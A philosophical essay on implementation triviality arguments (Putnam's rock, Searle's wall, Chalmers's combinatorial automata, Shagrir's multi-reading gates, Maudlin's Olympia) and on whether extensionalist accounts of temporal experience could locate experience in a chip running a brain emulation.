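The rock now follows the wheel's table, but Putnam also wants to show that being in state a *causes* the rock to go into state b. To do so, he assumes that electromagnetic and gravitational fields vary continuously, so the fields at the rock's surface have to match those just outside it. Someone who knew that the rock was in state a and knew the conditions at its surface could therefore work out its exact maximal state. They could then use that state, the laws of nature and the later surface conditions to work out that the rock would go into state b.

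The same method works for any other automaton without inputs. One lists the states the automaton would pass through and joins the rock's sets to match them.

The ordinary way of reading bits groups physical states by "or", since a 0 may be 10 millivolts or 11 or any other voltage up to the lower threshold. The objection that "r₁ or r₄" isn't a proper physical state would therefore also apply to ordinary bits. Chalmers does not rely on this objection, because he doubts that there is an objective line between natural and unnatural states that could support it.

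### A supply of new states

The mapping works because the rock has more states than the wheel. The three-position wheel can't implement a wheel with four positions in the same way. The mapping works for the first three seconds, but in the fourth the three-position wheel is back at position 1, which already stands for position 1 of the larger wheel and can't also stand for position 4.

A continuous substrate never has this shortage. Hemmo and Shenker (2022), in *The Multiple-Computations Theorem and the Physics of Singling Out a Computation*, point out that even a single particle confined to a small region has a continuous range of possible states, and that there are infinitely many ways to divide that range into groups. They describe an object that passes through eight states in turn. If "1" covers every other state, starting with the first, the object produces 10101010, but if "1" covers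 the first four, the same run of states produces 11110000.

The proof requires many states, but they don't have to be continuous. In *Why Computers Can't Feel Pain*, Bishop (2009) maps Turing's wheel onto a digital counter that goes from 1 to 6, grouping 1 with 4, 2 with 5, and 3 with 6. The counter is as discrete as the wheel, and the mapping works as long as the counter keeps counting. A continuous substrate has enough states for a run of any length.

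A register that holds the same eight bits for six seconds stays in one state when described in bits, and that state can stand for only one position of the wheel. But the register's voltages jitter and its temperature drifts, so its maximal state is always new, and Putnam's method works on it as well as on a rock. The method uses the differences that engineers ignore when they read a voltage as a bit.

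### Searle's wall

Two years after Putnam, Searle reached a similar conclusion in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, without a detailed proof. He said the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. A big enough wall, he argued, would be running every program, including any that the brain runs.

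Searle thought that a tighter definition of computation could probably avoid the conclusion that a wall runs WordStar. His deeper objection was that 0s and 1s are not physical features like mass. A carburettor has to produce a certain physical effect, which limits what it can be made of, but a computer can be made of anything to which people can assign 0s and 1s. He argued that computation therefore exists only relative to an observer who assigns them. Lerchner's mapmaker is a recent version of the same idea.

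Searle also considered the reply that the 0s and 1s are only shorthand, and that what matters is whether a system has discrete physical states and transitions between them. He answered that a physical state counts as computational only when someone gives it a computational role. He can therefore accept that the two resting voltages of a latch exist without an observer and still deny that they make up a computation.

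### What would have happened

Chalmers replies to both arguments by requiring more of the mapping. A table that takes state 1 to state 2 specifies what the machine would do whenever it was in state 1, not just what it did once. So *if* the physical system were in a state that maps onto 1, it *would* have to go into one that maps onto 2.

The rock fails this test even for the steps it actually takes. Putnam defined its states by what happened during six particular seconds. If a cloud had covered the sun in the third second, the rock would have cooled a little and entered a maximal state that belongs to none of the six sets. Putnam's omniscient observer avoids this difficulty only by knowing the conditions at the rock's surface in later seconds. Chalmers considers this illegitimate, because the rock's current state and the laws of nature should be enough to produce the next state.

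The rock also fails to match what the wheel would have done under other conditions. If someone had engaged the wheel's lever after two seconds, the wheel would have stayed at 3. The rock has nothing that corresponds to the lever, and the mapping covers only the run in which nobody engaged it.

Chalmers then shows how to repair much of Putnam's result. His construction uses an object with a clock, which is any part that reliably passes through a long series of states, and a dial, which is any part that stays at its setting. For example, an automaton without inputs might alternate between states A and B or between states C and D, depending on where it starts. With the dial at setting 1, the clock's successive states stand for A, B, A, B and so on. With the dial at setting 2, they stand for C, D, C, D. If the dial was actually at 1, the object would still have gone reliably from C to D had it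 been at 2, so the mapping also covers the half of the automaton's state table that the actual run never used. Every object with a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton without inputs. Chalmers concludes that such automata have too little structure to describe a mind.

Automata with inputs are harder to imitate, because the same state can lead to different successors. But an object can imitate them if it keeps a record of its inputs, such as a list of every lever setting so far. Each list can then stand for the position the wheel would have reached after those settings. If the wheel starts in position 1, for example, the list "off, off, on" can stand for position 3. So an object with a dial and such a record implements every automaton that has the same inputs and outputs as the object.

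Chalmers finds this result hard to accept. One machine outputs 0 whatever number it receives. Another carries out a long calculation to find out whether the number is prime, then outputs 0 whatever the result. If the first machine also has a dial and a record of its inputs, it counts under these rules as carrying out the long calculation too.

### Separate parts

To exclude such cases, Chalmers proposes what he calls a combinatorial state automaton, which replaces each single state with a list of values, one for each part of the state. The table specifies how each part's next value depends on the present values of the others. A physical system implements the automaton only if each part corresponds to a separate region of the system and the regions affect one another as the table specifies.

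A two-bit counter, which goes through 00, 01, 10 and 11, is a simple example. The right bit changes at every tick, and the left bit changes only when the right bit is 1. To find this counter in a rock, one would have to assign each bit its own region, and changing only the right bit's region would have to alter what the left bit's region does next. An engineer can change the right bit in a chip with two latches and a few gates and see the left bit respond, but there is no reason to expect this of two regions of a rock.

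Keeping a record of past inputs is no longer practical, either. If each part recorded only its own inputs, it would hold no information about the other parts and couldn't respond to them. Each part would have to record the whole state of every part at every step. With three parts, the system would triple in size at each step. After 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as large as at the start. By step 168, which takes 168 nanoseconds to reach at 1 gigahertz, it would need more atoms than the observable universe contains, even if it had started with one.

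Chalmers's definition still allows some trivial implementations. Everything implements an automaton with one state, and almost everything implements one with two. Clocks and dials still implement all automata that have neither inputs nor parts. The impossibly large systems would still count as implementations if they could exist, which Chalmers regards as a flaw in his definition. He suggests also requiring a single kind of causal mechanism behind each step in the table, but doesn't develop the idea.

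His condition on regions may also be too strict for real computers, because an operating system moves data around in memory and a variable's value may not stay in one place. Chalmers proposes treating this in two stages. The hardware implements a complicated automaton with fixed regions, and a mathematical relation then connects that automaton to the program.

These conditions are enough to answer Searle's example of the wall. Chalmers accepts that an observer may choose among several true computational descriptions of one system, but denies that the observer makes them true. He is right that this is a much weaker relativity than Searle had in mind. It still allows one machine to carry out several computations at once, and that possibility is harder to rule out.

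### One device, two gates

Shagrir, in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, accepts all of Chalmers's reply to Putnam and poses a problem within it. He describes a device with two inputs, whose voltages fall into three ranges: low (0–2.5 volts), middle (2.5–5 volts) and high (5–10 volts). Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise.

| | Input 2 low | Input 2 middle | Input 2 high |
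|---|---|---|---|
| **Input 1 low** | low | middle | middle |
| **Input 1 middle** | middle | middle | middle |
| **Input 1 high** | middle | middle | high |

If only high voltage counts as 1, the output is 1 exactly when both inputs are 1, so the device is an AND gate. If middle and high voltages both count as 1, the output is 0 exactly when both inputs are 0, so the device is an OR gate. Both readings hold for every possible input and use ordinary voltages in ordinary ranges. Neither requires grouping physical states from different times, such as a rock's state at noon and its state three seconds later.

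Shagrir also describes a device that is an AND gate on both readings. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if at least one is low, and middle otherwise. If both inputs are at 3 volts, a middle voltage, so is the output. On one reading the gate has received two 0s and put out a 0, and on the other it has received two 1s and put out a 1. Shagrir argues that one could build large machines from such devices. If running the right program were enough for a mind, he says, such a machine could have two minds at once, one seeing a red wall and the other a blue one.

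But not every pair of gates can share a device in this way. An inverter can't work on both readings, because it must output a high voltage (1) if a middle voltage counts as 0, and a low voltage (0) if a middle voltage counts as 1. Another of Shagrir's examples, a device that is supposed to be XOR on one reading and NAND on the other, fails for the same kind of reason. When one input is high and the other is in the middle, XOR requires a high output and NAND a low one.

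Using four voltage levels avoids this problem. The two upper levels count as 1 on one reading, and the second and fourth levels count as 1 on the other. Each wire then carries two independent bits, and a suitable device can apply any gate to one and any gate to the other. But the hardware now distinguishes four levels, and it seems natural to say that it really carries out two computations. Chalmers already allowed for that case, since one computer can run two programs, and he would not object to two minds in one machine either.

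The regrouping requires a device that keeps three or more levels apart. An ordinary gate keeps only two apart, because it erases differences within the range for each bit value.

### Swapping the labels

People can swap the names 0 and 1 in any circuit, which turns AND gates into OR gates and vice versa but leaves inverters unchanged.

A four-bit adder that receives 0001 and 0111 puts out 1000, so it adds 1 and 7 and gets 8. With the labels 0 and 1 exchanged, the same voltages read 1110, 1000 and 0111, which is 14, 8 and 7. The relabelled machine computes a different function from addition, but an equally regular one. For every pair of inputs, it adds the two numbers, adds 1, and drops anything above four bits. Here 14 + 8 + 1 is 23, and 23 − 16 is 7.

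In *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?*, Stoica (2023) uses alternative conventions of this sort to argue that a computer can't have an unambiguous thought even about a number. He says the convention seems objective because the user interface anchors it. The argument has some force for thoughts about numbers, since nothing in the adder determines whether it is adding two numbers or adding them and then adding 1.

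Exchanging the names matters less for computational functionalism, because it doesn't change the pattern of causes. The same wires still affect the same other wires under the same conditions. Someone who thinks experience depends on this pattern can say the two readings describe one computation in different notation. The regrouped device is a worse problem, because on its two readings the machine may be at different points in its table at the same moment.

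### Can the surroundings decide?

One reply is that a device's surroundings determine which reading is right. If the three-level device drives a robot's arm, and the arm moves for any output above 2.5 volts, then the middle and high levels count as the same value and the device is an OR gate. Gualtiero Piccinini has defended a proposal of this kind.

Shagrir answers that the arm can have three levels too. It could stay still for a low output, move slightly for a middle one, and move fully for a high one. Someone then has to decide whether a slight movement counts as moving. One could require particular physical movements instead, but then a robot with metal arms could never run the same computation as a person, and functionalists want to allow that it could. In the later book *The Nature of Physical Computation* (2022), Shagrir holds that what a system represents helps determine what it computes.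 That would settle many cases, but anyone who accepts this view can no longer use computation alone to explain how anything comes to represent something.

Hemmo and Shenker generalize the difficulty. On the minimal account they adopt, a computation consists of a physical process and a way of dividing the system's states into groups that count as 1 and 0. They offer a multiple-computations theorem, according to which physical systems complex enough to compute carry out more than one computation at once. They argue that it follows from statistical mechanics, the physics of systems with many particles, where one must also group exact states into coarser ones, such as all those with the same volume or energy, and nothing in the exact state singles out one grouping.

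Adding a measuring device doesn't help, they argue, because the device has many groupings of its own. One of its features may be correlated with the voltages in a laptop and another with the laptop's gravity. Establishing that the first correlation is the one that counts would require another device to measure the measuring device, and so on without end. They stop the regress by identifying an observer's experience with one particular physical feature of the brain. The laptop features that count are then the ones correlated with that brain feature. But this view implies that the physical feature, rather than running the right program, makes the experience what it is.

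Hemmo and Shenker are right that a laptop's exact state belongs to infinitely many groups. But one can disagree with their claim that groupings which reveal neat regularities are no more real than cumbersome ones. The circuit returns to the group of voltages that count as 0, and it doesn't return to most other groups. They would answer that other groupings may show regularities that people don't notice. They may be right, but that is no reason to think the cumbersome groupings do.

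Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Computation in Context*, argues that computational descriptions wouldn't have to be trivial even if everything computed everything, because people describe a system relative to a way of regarding it that the context makes relevant. In the same way, a stack of playing cards is one deck and 52 cards, and both counts are informative. This may be enough for engineering and much of science. Functionalists about experience need more, since whether something is in pain can't depend on what people are asking about it.

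### Robust mappings

Anderson and Piccinini make the most detailed recent attempt to restrict the mapping in *The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024). They add a condition they call physical-computational equivalence, which requires the physical states to carry exactly as much information about the course of the computation as the computational states they map onto.

Kersten (2026), in *Neal Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini, The Physical Signature of Computation*, explains how Anderson and Piccinini use this condition about information to grade mappings. A mapping is weak if the physical states and transitions merely match the computational ones. It is robust if it also meets the condition, and strong if an agent could also use the system to compute. They reject an argument modelled on Chalmers's automata because its mapping is only weak.

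The object with a record of the lever settings shows how the condition works. When Turing's wheel is at position 3, it may have come from 2 with the lever off, or it may already have been at 3 with the lever on. The position alone doesn't show which happened, but the object's record does. The object's physical state therefore carries more information about the computation than "position 3" does, so the mapping fails.

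Shagrir's three-level device seems to fail as well. On the AND reading, an output of 0 can come from three input pairs: 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 0. But a low output voltage can come only from two low inputs, so the voltage carries more information about the inputs than the 0 does. On the OR reading, a high output voltage shows that both inputs were 1, which an output of 1 doesn't. Only the reading with three values keeps all the information in the voltages. This fits Anderson and Piccinini's claim that their condition removes the groupings on which arguments for indeterminacy depend. The condition still allows 0 and 1 to be swapped, though, because two sets of names for the same states carry the same information.

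It is difficult to say which physical states the condition should cover. A latch that has just switched is slightly warmer than one that has not, so the complete state of a working laptop contains traces of earlier steps that the bits no longer record. If the condition applied to complete states, no laptop would compute anything. It therefore has to apply to selected quantities, such as the settled voltages in the registers, and the reason for selecting them can't already assume that they carry the computation.

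### What attractors and clocks contribute

The philosopher Matthias Scheutz had raised this point against Chalmers in 2001. As Shagrir reports, Scheutz held that Putnam's result might return if nothing restricts how one may group physical states. He proposed taking the grouping from an established physical theory, such as circuit theory. Shagrir objects that engineers can choose circuit theory because it suits their purposes, but functionalists can't appeal to purposes because they hope to explain minds without presupposing any.

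If a computer's steps exist only in its description, nothing in the hardware would favour one way of grouping voltages or dividing time over another. Functionalists would then have little reply to the proofs that anything computes everything, and would have to hope that Chalmers's conditions about causes and parts were enough to answer them.

Attractors provide a restriction on these mappings that doesn't depend on purposes. In a powered latch, a valid 0 remains a 0 after a small disturbance. Putnam's states lack this tolerance because the set r₁ contains only the maximal states through which the rock actually passed in one second. Those states form a path with no width, so the slightest disturbance moves the rock into a state to which the mapping assigns no meaning. Cotler and Rezchikov's definition also rules out such a mapping, because it requires solid regions and a decoder that does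 little computation.

A clock restricts how times can be grouped into steps. Putnam could have chosen intervals of one second or a thousandth of a second, or made each interval longer than the last, and the rock would have fitted any choice. The registers of a clocked chip take in new values at particular moments, so an observer who assumes twice as many steps will find that half of them change nothing.

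Even together, these restrictions don't single out one computation. A two-bit counter also contains a machine that alternates between 0 and 1, which someone can find by ignoring the right bit and reading the left one at every second tick. In a device with three attractors per wire, such as Shagrir's, someone can count two of the attractors as one. A chip with 64 latches has 2⁶⁴ labellings, about 18 billion billion, that fit its attractors and its clock, because 0 and 1 can be swapped separately on each wire.

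Discreteness is also not enough to rule out trivial implementations. Bishop's counter is discrete, and it still implements Turing's wheel. A clock with a dial is discrete too if both move in clicks. Chalmers excludes these cases by requiring separate parts that respond to one another, and a continuous machine could meet a requirement of that kind. Discrete hardware narrows the choice of states, but it is mainly the causal connections between parts that rule out rocks.

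### Machinery that never runs

In *Computation and Consciousness* (1989), the philosopher Tim Maudlin argued that those causal connections create a problem, because computation depends partly on what would have happened in other circumstances, while experience seems to depend only on what does happen.

Maudlin imagines a computer made of water troughs, in which a full trough stands for 1 and an empty one for 0. It runs a program that, according to functionalists, produces an experience. He then designs a second machine, Olympia, for one particular run of that program. An arm moves along a row of troughs, filling and emptying them in an order he has worked out beforehand, so that they match every step of the run. Olympia can't respond to any other input, so by Chalmers's standard it doesn't run the program.

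Maudlin now connects copies of the original computer to Olympia. If any trough were not in its planned state, a copy would take over and continue correctly. With the copies attached, Olympia would respond correctly to every input, so it runs the program. But on the planned run, every trough is in its planned state, so no copy starts. If rust had jammed the copies, the troughs would have filled and emptied in exactly the same way, but Olympia would not have been running the program. Functionalists would have to say that rust on idle machinery can remove an experience.

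The argument relies on a principle that Bishop quotes from Maudlin: two systems that go through precisely the same physical activity over a period have the same experiences, if any, during it. Functionalists can reject this principle. Chalmers notes that a system's computational organisation includes what it would have done in other circumstances, and says that Maudlin's argument needs separate treatment. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) classify this kind of objection as one against computational functionalism that doesn't by itself rule out conscious digital machines. A digital machine might be conscious because of its physical activity, whatever program it was running.

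Bishop (2009), in *A Cognitive Computation Fallacy?*, combines Maudlin's principle with Putnam's proof in an argument he calls "Dancing with Pixies". Suppose that a robot has experiences because of the program it runs. Once its inputs over a few minutes are fixed, the program follows a single path with no branches. That path can be mapped onto a counter, or onto any open system. If following the path was enough for experience in the robot, it is enough in those systems too, so there are tiny minds in every rock. Bishop considers this absurd and concludes that running a program isn't enough for experience.

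Chalmers replies that the rock would not have responded to other inputs. Bishop answers by changing the robot one instruction at a time. Wherever the program chooses between two paths, he deletes the path it doesn't take and replaces the choice with a command to continue. In the end the robot can follow only one path, and Bishop finds it hard to believe that deleting unused paths made its experience disappear. Ron Chrisley objects that the deletions change what actually happens, because the robot no longer carries out the tests. Bishop responds that compilers, the programs that translate code for a machine, routinely remove tests whose result is certain, such as whether 11 is greater than 10. If carrying out such tests produced experience, whether a robot was conscious could depend on the compiler.

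Compilers show at most that removing one idle test makes no difference. It doesn't follow that removing all of them makes none, just as a rope can lose any one fibre but not every fibre. The stripped-down robot also differs from the rock, because it still has many parts that act on one another during the run, while a rock treated as a counter has only a number that goes up. Someone who agrees that only actual events matter can still hold that those events must include one part affecting another.

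Colin Klein's 2008 reply to Maudlin similarly proposes that a system computes when its parts exercise their own dispositions. A disposition is a tendency to do something in certain conditions, as salt tends to dissolve in water. An AND gate that receives two 1s and outputs a 1 exercises a disposition that comes from its own material and structure. It doesn't matter whether machinery elsewhere would have handled a different input. On this view, a system can run a program for some inputs and not for others, and jamming the idle copies doesn't affect whether Olympia computes on the planned run.

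Klein's proposal removes the rust problem, but a disposition is still partly about what would happen. Critics can ask why an experience should depend on an unexercised tendency inside a gate any more than on an idle machine beside it. Klein can answer that the gate's tendencies are exercised when it operates, and that he needs no others.

The same issue arises for the discreteness of the hardware, because an attractor is a state to which a system *would* return after a disturbance. If a latch sat at exactly 0 volts and nothing ever disturbed it, the fact that it has two separate states would be entirely a fact about what would happen under other conditions. By Maudlin's principle, that fact could make no difference to any experience. But in an actual latch, heat constantly disturbs the voltage, and the feedback between the two inverters keeps pulling it back. So a powered latch continuously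 exercises its disposition to return, even when the bit it holds doesn't change.

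## Whether extended experience can be located in the continuous hardware

A powered latch is never quite at rest, so a chip contains continuous activity even while its bits stay the same. Extensionalists, who hold that an experience of change is itself spread over time and has briefer experiences as parts, may hope to find such experiences in that activity. Whether they can depends on what their view requires of a physical system.

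### What extensionalists require

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dainton's book *Stream of Consciousness* takes no stand on how experience relates to the physical world, beyond assuming that consciousness is an irreducible part of reality. In *The Temporal Structure of Experience*, Ian Phillips (2014) defends what he calls the naïve view, that experience itself has the order, succession, simultaneity and relative duration that the listener hears, though the match doesn't extend to details too fine for the listener to notice. For example, someone who hears a C before a D has the experience of the C first, and someone who hears one knock as longer than another has a longer experience of it.

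These are claims about experience, not about neurons or transistors. To get a requirement on hardware, one has to add the Temporal Identity Principle, on which an experience occupies the same interval as its physical correlate. If a listener hears C give way to D, the physical process behind the experience must then

- last as long as the experience does
- have an earlier part that underlies hearing the C and a later part that underlies hearing the D
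- relate those parts in a way that helps explain why the listener hears a succession.

This list is a reconstruction. As an atomist, Geoff Lee would accept only the requirement about duration.

Phillips also claims that facts about a stretch of experience are more basic than facts about the instants within it, and explain them. On this view, when a batsman watches a ball travel down the pitch for half a second, he is seeing the ball move at any one instant only because that instant falls within the half-second of seeing.

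Phillips argues for extended experience in an earlier paper, *Perceiving Temporal Properties* (2008). He starts from the observation that people can judge the timing of their experiences only by attending to the timing of what they perceive. They therefore judge that an experience of succession is itself successive. He adds that experience can't systematically seem one way on careful reflection and be another, so the judgement must be right, at least in general.

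Daniel Dennett objects that this confuses the time represented with the time of representing. He argues that an experience of succession needn't be successive, just as an experience of green needn't be green. Phillips answers that experiences have no colour but do occur in time. A novel can tell events in any order because its pages have no timing of their own. A film does have timing, and within a scene the order of the images normally matches the order of the events. A computer's stored record is like the novel because it has no timing of its own, while the running computer has timing, as the film does. A retentionalist, who thinks a momentary experience can represent a stretch of time, could be satisfied with the stored record, but an extensionalist needs the running process.

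### Duration without continuity

None of this obviously requires mathematical continuity. In *Consciousness & Continuity*, the philosopher Andrew Lee argues that even a perfectly smooth experience could be discrete. Suppose a person can experience only a limited number of pitches, and an experience consists of a limited number of moments. A rising tone is smooth if each moment brings either the same pitch or the next one up. C followed by F sharp is not smooth, because it skips the pitches between them. Nothing in the smooth case would feel like a jump, so introspection can't settle whether experience is continuous. Lee treats the continuity of the brain processes behind experience as a separate question.

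Dainton thinks of experience as continuous, and Lee quotes him as calling it infinitely divisible. But infinite divisibility wouldn't require a constantly changing voltage. If a latch holds a 1 for 10 milliseconds, one can divide that period into halves, quarters and so on without end. This requires time to be continuous, and an unchanging bit can last through continuous time just as a rising voltage can.

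Discrete states can last for some time, and the worry that extensionalists would find only a row of static states in a computer rests partly on confusing "discrete" with "momentary". A stored bit always has some duration, though the snapshots of the cinematic model may have none. At 1 gigahertz a register holds its bit for most of a nanosecond, and a memory chip can hold one for as long as it has power.

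Some extensionalists require more than duration. Dainton thinks experience has a built-in flow. Brian O'Shaughnessy, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that experience is constantly renewed even when neither its type nor its content changes. Matthew Soteriou distinguishes processes, which unfold over time, from states, which do not. On these views, the physical basis of an experience probably has to be an activity. But an activity can proceed in small steps, so this requirement is weaker than requiring continuity.

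In *The (lack of) mental life of some machines* (2012), Fekete and Shimon Edelman conclude that if machines can be conscious at all, only continuous-time analog systems can. An extensionalist may agree, but extensionalism alone doesn't imply that conclusion.

### Half a second of listening, run slowly

Suppose engineers have built an emulation of a listener's brain and it has experiences. Each step of the program advances the simulated brain by 1 ms and takes 10 ms on a 1-gigahertz chip. The simulated listener hears a C and then a D, each for a quarter of a second.

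| | Simulated time | Steps | Real time | Clock cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 1 ms | 1 | 10 ms | 10 million |
| Hearing the C | 250 ms | 250 | 2.5 s | 2.5 billion |
| Hearing C give way to D | 500 ms | 500 | 5 s | 5 billion |

By the Temporal Identity Principle, an experience with this whole run as its basis lasts five seconds. That leaves open whether it would seem to last five seconds. Phillips accepts that if someone experiences an event as lasting two seconds, the experience must last two seconds, but he argues that people experience one thing as lasting longer than another, not durations in seconds. In the emulation the C and the D each take 2.5 seconds, so their relative durations are right. Mogensen, in *Welfare and Felt Duration*, notes that a digital mind running at an unusual speed would presumably find its own normal rate neither fast nor slow.

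The slow run is more awkward for the claim that an experience seems extended *because* it really is, which is part of extensionalism as Graziani defines it. The emulated listener takes in half a second's worth of sound as a whole, but the process takes ten times as long. To keep this explanation, an extensionalist has to restate it in terms of proportions.

That leaves the question of what, in those five seconds, the experience is. There are at least four candidates.

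### All the voltages, including the transients

The simplest proposal is that the experience is everything the voltages do during the five seconds. This process has duration and parts and is as continuous as anything in a chip.

Pruss (2017), in *Consciousness in transitions*, gives an argument that points this way, though he doesn't connect it with extensionalism. A processor alternates between changing state and waiting for the next tick. If someone cooled it almost to absolute zero while it was waiting, it would keep its state, but it is hard to believe that a frozen computer would be conscious. Ordinary waiting is functionally much like being frozen, so a computer that is conscious because it computes is probably conscious only while it is changing state.

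By "transitions" Pruss means the whole burst of activity after each tick, not the passage of a single wire from 0 to 1. In the 1-gigahertz cycle described earlier, the burst lasts 680 picoseconds and the wires then hold steady for most of the remaining 320. The five-second experience would consist of five billion bursts, adding up to 3.4 seconds, with a short pause after each. An extensionalist could say that the pauses belong to the experience as rests belong to a piece of music. But one who insists that experience must constantly change can't easily accept a billion pauses a second.

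A more basic objection is that the exact course of a transient makes no difference to the computation. If engineers swapped the transistors for slightly slower ones, so that each gate took 25 ps instead of 20, the longest path would settle after 850 ps, still in time for the next tick. Every register would store the same bits, and the emulated listener would give the same reports. A computational functionalist therefore can't claim that the slower transistors would change the experience. At most, she can claim that *some* transition has to occur, since no bit changes without one.

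An extensionalist can reply by giving up computational functionalism, the view that computational structure alone is enough for consciousness. Eric Schwitzgebel's *Bare Functionalism Versus Digital Computational Functionalism* distinguishes this view from a weaker functionalism that doesn't make that claim. Someone who holds the weaker view can also require a certain kind of physical process. This is consistent, but she then needs a reason to think that the shape of a 20-picosecond voltage change matters for consciousness.

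The transients also contain nothing that corresponds to the change from C to D that the listener hears. An emulation stores the voltage of a simulated nerve cell as a binary number. When that number goes up from 7 to 8, the bits change from 0111 to 1000, so the voltage falls on three wires and rises on one. A steady increase in the simulated brain therefore appears in the chip as a mix of rises and falls, each lasting a fraction of a nanosecond.

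A similar complaint applies to brains, since a nerve impulse lasts about a millisecond and no single impulse resembles a melody. Phillips's view requires a match only at the scale the listener can notice, so jumbled detail below that scale is no objection to it. This is a good reply, but if the experience matches only events lasting many milliseconds, the extensionalist needs those longer events rather than the transients.

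The same program could run on a chip that used light, or in principle on Maudlin's water troughs, and the transients would be completely different. If the transients are part of the experience, the listener in the troughs has a different experience from the listener in the chip, even though both describe their experiences in the same words. People who believe that the substrate matters often accept this, but it is hard to reconcile with Phillips's own argument, which relies on the premise that experience can't systematically seem to have one temporal order and really have another. If a change of hardware could alter the felt order of events while leaving every judgement about that order the same, at least one of the two listeners would be systematically wrong.

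### States that last

A computational functionalist might prefer to identify the experience with the computational states, understood as things that persist. At the end of each step, the emulation's memory holds a complete set of values for the simulated brain. Suppose the computer builds the next set separately and switches to it when it is ready. Each set then remains current for 10 ms, and 500 of them fill the five seconds. The first 250 underlie hearing the C, and the other 250 underlie hearing the D. Neither Dainton nor Phillips makes this proposal, which combines a fact about memory with the extensionalist's requirements.

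Locating experience in the stable states avoids the trouble with transients, because the program defines those states. But nothing happens while a state stays the same. If Soteriou is right that experience is a process, 10 milliseconds of unchanged memory isn't a piece of experience, just as a paused film isn't motion. Pruss's example of a frozen processor illustrates the same difficulty.

One answer is that holding a bit takes activity. The feedback in a latch keeps correcting small disturbances, which is at least a kind of constant renewal. But freezing the latch would remove most of the thermal noise and so most of the correcting, and it would be odd if that made the listener's experience fade. A better answer is that only the whole sequence needs to change over time. Going through 500 different states is a process even if each state is static while it lasts, just as a staircase goes up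 even though each step is flat. Dainton would probably not accept this, since he thinks even the briefest parts of an experience flow. Andrew Lee's discrete model of smooth experience is compatible with it.

The more serious problem is that the computation doesn't determine how long its states last. Many simulations take longer to compute a step when more cells are firing. Suppose the C excites the simulated brain more than the D does, so that steps take 15 ms during the C and 5 ms during the D. The run still takes five seconds, but the C now lasts 3.75 seconds and the D only 1.25. The program and the states it passes through are the same. The emulated listener reports two notes of equal length, because her simulated brain went through 250 steps for each.

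On Phillips's view, notes that seem equally long require equally long experiences. So if her experience is the series of lasting states, either the notes seem to her to have different lengths, which she denies, or they seem equally long although her experiences of them are not, which contradicts Phillips's view. The same problem arises if her experience is all the voltages in the hardware, since the voltages take just as long as the states.

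### A computation with a timetable

The uneven run suggests including timing in the definition of a computation. The ordinary definition mentions only the order of the steps, and Campero and colleagues point out that physical time plays no role in it. They compare a running program with a description of it written along a wall. The states are in the same order in both, but the two seem to differ in an important way, and time is part of the difference.

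Engineers already work with tasks in which timing matters. If the computer that fires a car's airbag gets the right answer a second late, it has failed. Campero and colleagues cite Brendan Ritchie and Colin Klein, who argue that correct timing is part of what a real-time system like this computes.

For the emulation, let tₖ be the real time at which step k ends. A timetable could require

tₖ₊₁ − tₖ = c × 1 ms

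with the same c for every step, give or take a small tolerance. In the regular run c is 10. In the uneven run it drops from 15 to 5 halfway through, so that run fails to carry out the timed computation. One could also insist that c be 1, but then the ten-times-slow emulation wouldn't qualify at all. Phillips's denial that people experience durations in seconds fits the version that lets c take any constant value. Since the naïve view ignores details that a listener can't notice, the tolerance could be whatever difference in duration she is unable to detect.

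This proposal goes beyond what Campero and colleagues report by applying real-time computing to extended experience. It has the advantage that an emulated listener's correct judgments about relative durations in the simulation are also true of the physical process. She judges durations from what happens in her simulated brain, which depends on the number of steps, and the timetable makes real time proportional to that number. Different hardware also gives the same experience if it keeps the same proportions, even if its transients differ.

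But engineers could make the steps of the uneven run equal in length by having the computer wait 10 ms after each short step. Every step would then take 15 ms, and the run would take 7.5 seconds. The waits would change none of the values in memory and none of the reports. If the shape of a transient can't matter because it makes no difference to the computation, then for the same reason an idle wait doesn't seem to matter either.

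There is a good reply for a system that deals with the outside world. If the emulated listener is accompanying a live pianist, timing is plainly part of her task, because a late step makes her play a note in the wrong place. A sealed emulation with simulated sounds has no such task. One can still define its computation to include timing, but it is hard to see why the definition should affect what the listener hears. Campero and colleagues think a timing requirement departs from the letter of computational functionalism but keeps to its spirit. That seems right for the accompanist but doubtful for the sealed emulation.

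### Long runs of steps

Phillips's half-second stretches suggest a coarser candidate for the experience, a process whose parts are themselves long runs of steps. The part in which the listener hears the C runs from step 1 to step 250 and contains 2.5 billion cycles. The cycles make up the process as water molecules make up a wave, and no single molecule has the wave's shape or travels across the pond with it. Phillips writes about people, not chips, so the application to an emulation is a reconstruction.

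The coarse process holds up well against the objections so far. It stays the same if the transistors are replaced with slower ones, and a chip that uses light can contain it too. It has an earlier part for the C and a later part for the D, and nothing within either part needs to look like a note. But its steps must still be roughly even for the two notes to take up equal amounts of real time, so it still needs the timetable or something close to it.

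It also handles a case that is hard to explain if experience is located in very short intervals. In the cutaneous rabbit illusion, an experimenter delivers five quick taps at the wrist, five more 10 centimetres up the arm and another five 10 centimetres above those. People feel the taps as spread out along the arm, with the second tap a little above the wrist. If the experimenter stops after the first five, people feel all five at the wrist. Where they feel the second tap therefore depends on taps that come after it.

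With taps 50 ms apart, the sixth comes 200 ms after the second. The emulation takes 200 steps, or two seconds of real time, to cover that interval. Nobody could tell where the listener feels the second tap by examining only the cycles around it. Phillips explains this by saying that the basic fact concerns the whole stretch, so there is no separate fact about the second tap for the later ones to change. Dainton prefers to say that the experience is delayed until the brain has settled on an interpretation. The emulation could be described either way.

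A critic may say that a chip doesn't support the idea that the whole is prior to its parts, because each step of the program depends on the step before it, and the first 250 steps would have gone exactly the same if someone had switched off the power after them. But physics describes brains in the same way, so the objection isn't specific to computers. Phillips's priority claim has to be about what makes something an experience rather than about causation.

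It is harder to say whether the parts add up to an experience of succession. *Temporal Experiences and Their Parts* starts its objection to extensionalism from a claim extensionalists themselves insist on, that a whole experience of succession is more than its parts in a row. In the emulation, something has to connect the run for the C with the run for the D. The obvious connection is memory, since the values at step 251 contain traces of the C. But if a trace is enough, Geoff Lee can say that the trace explains the experience without the earlier run.

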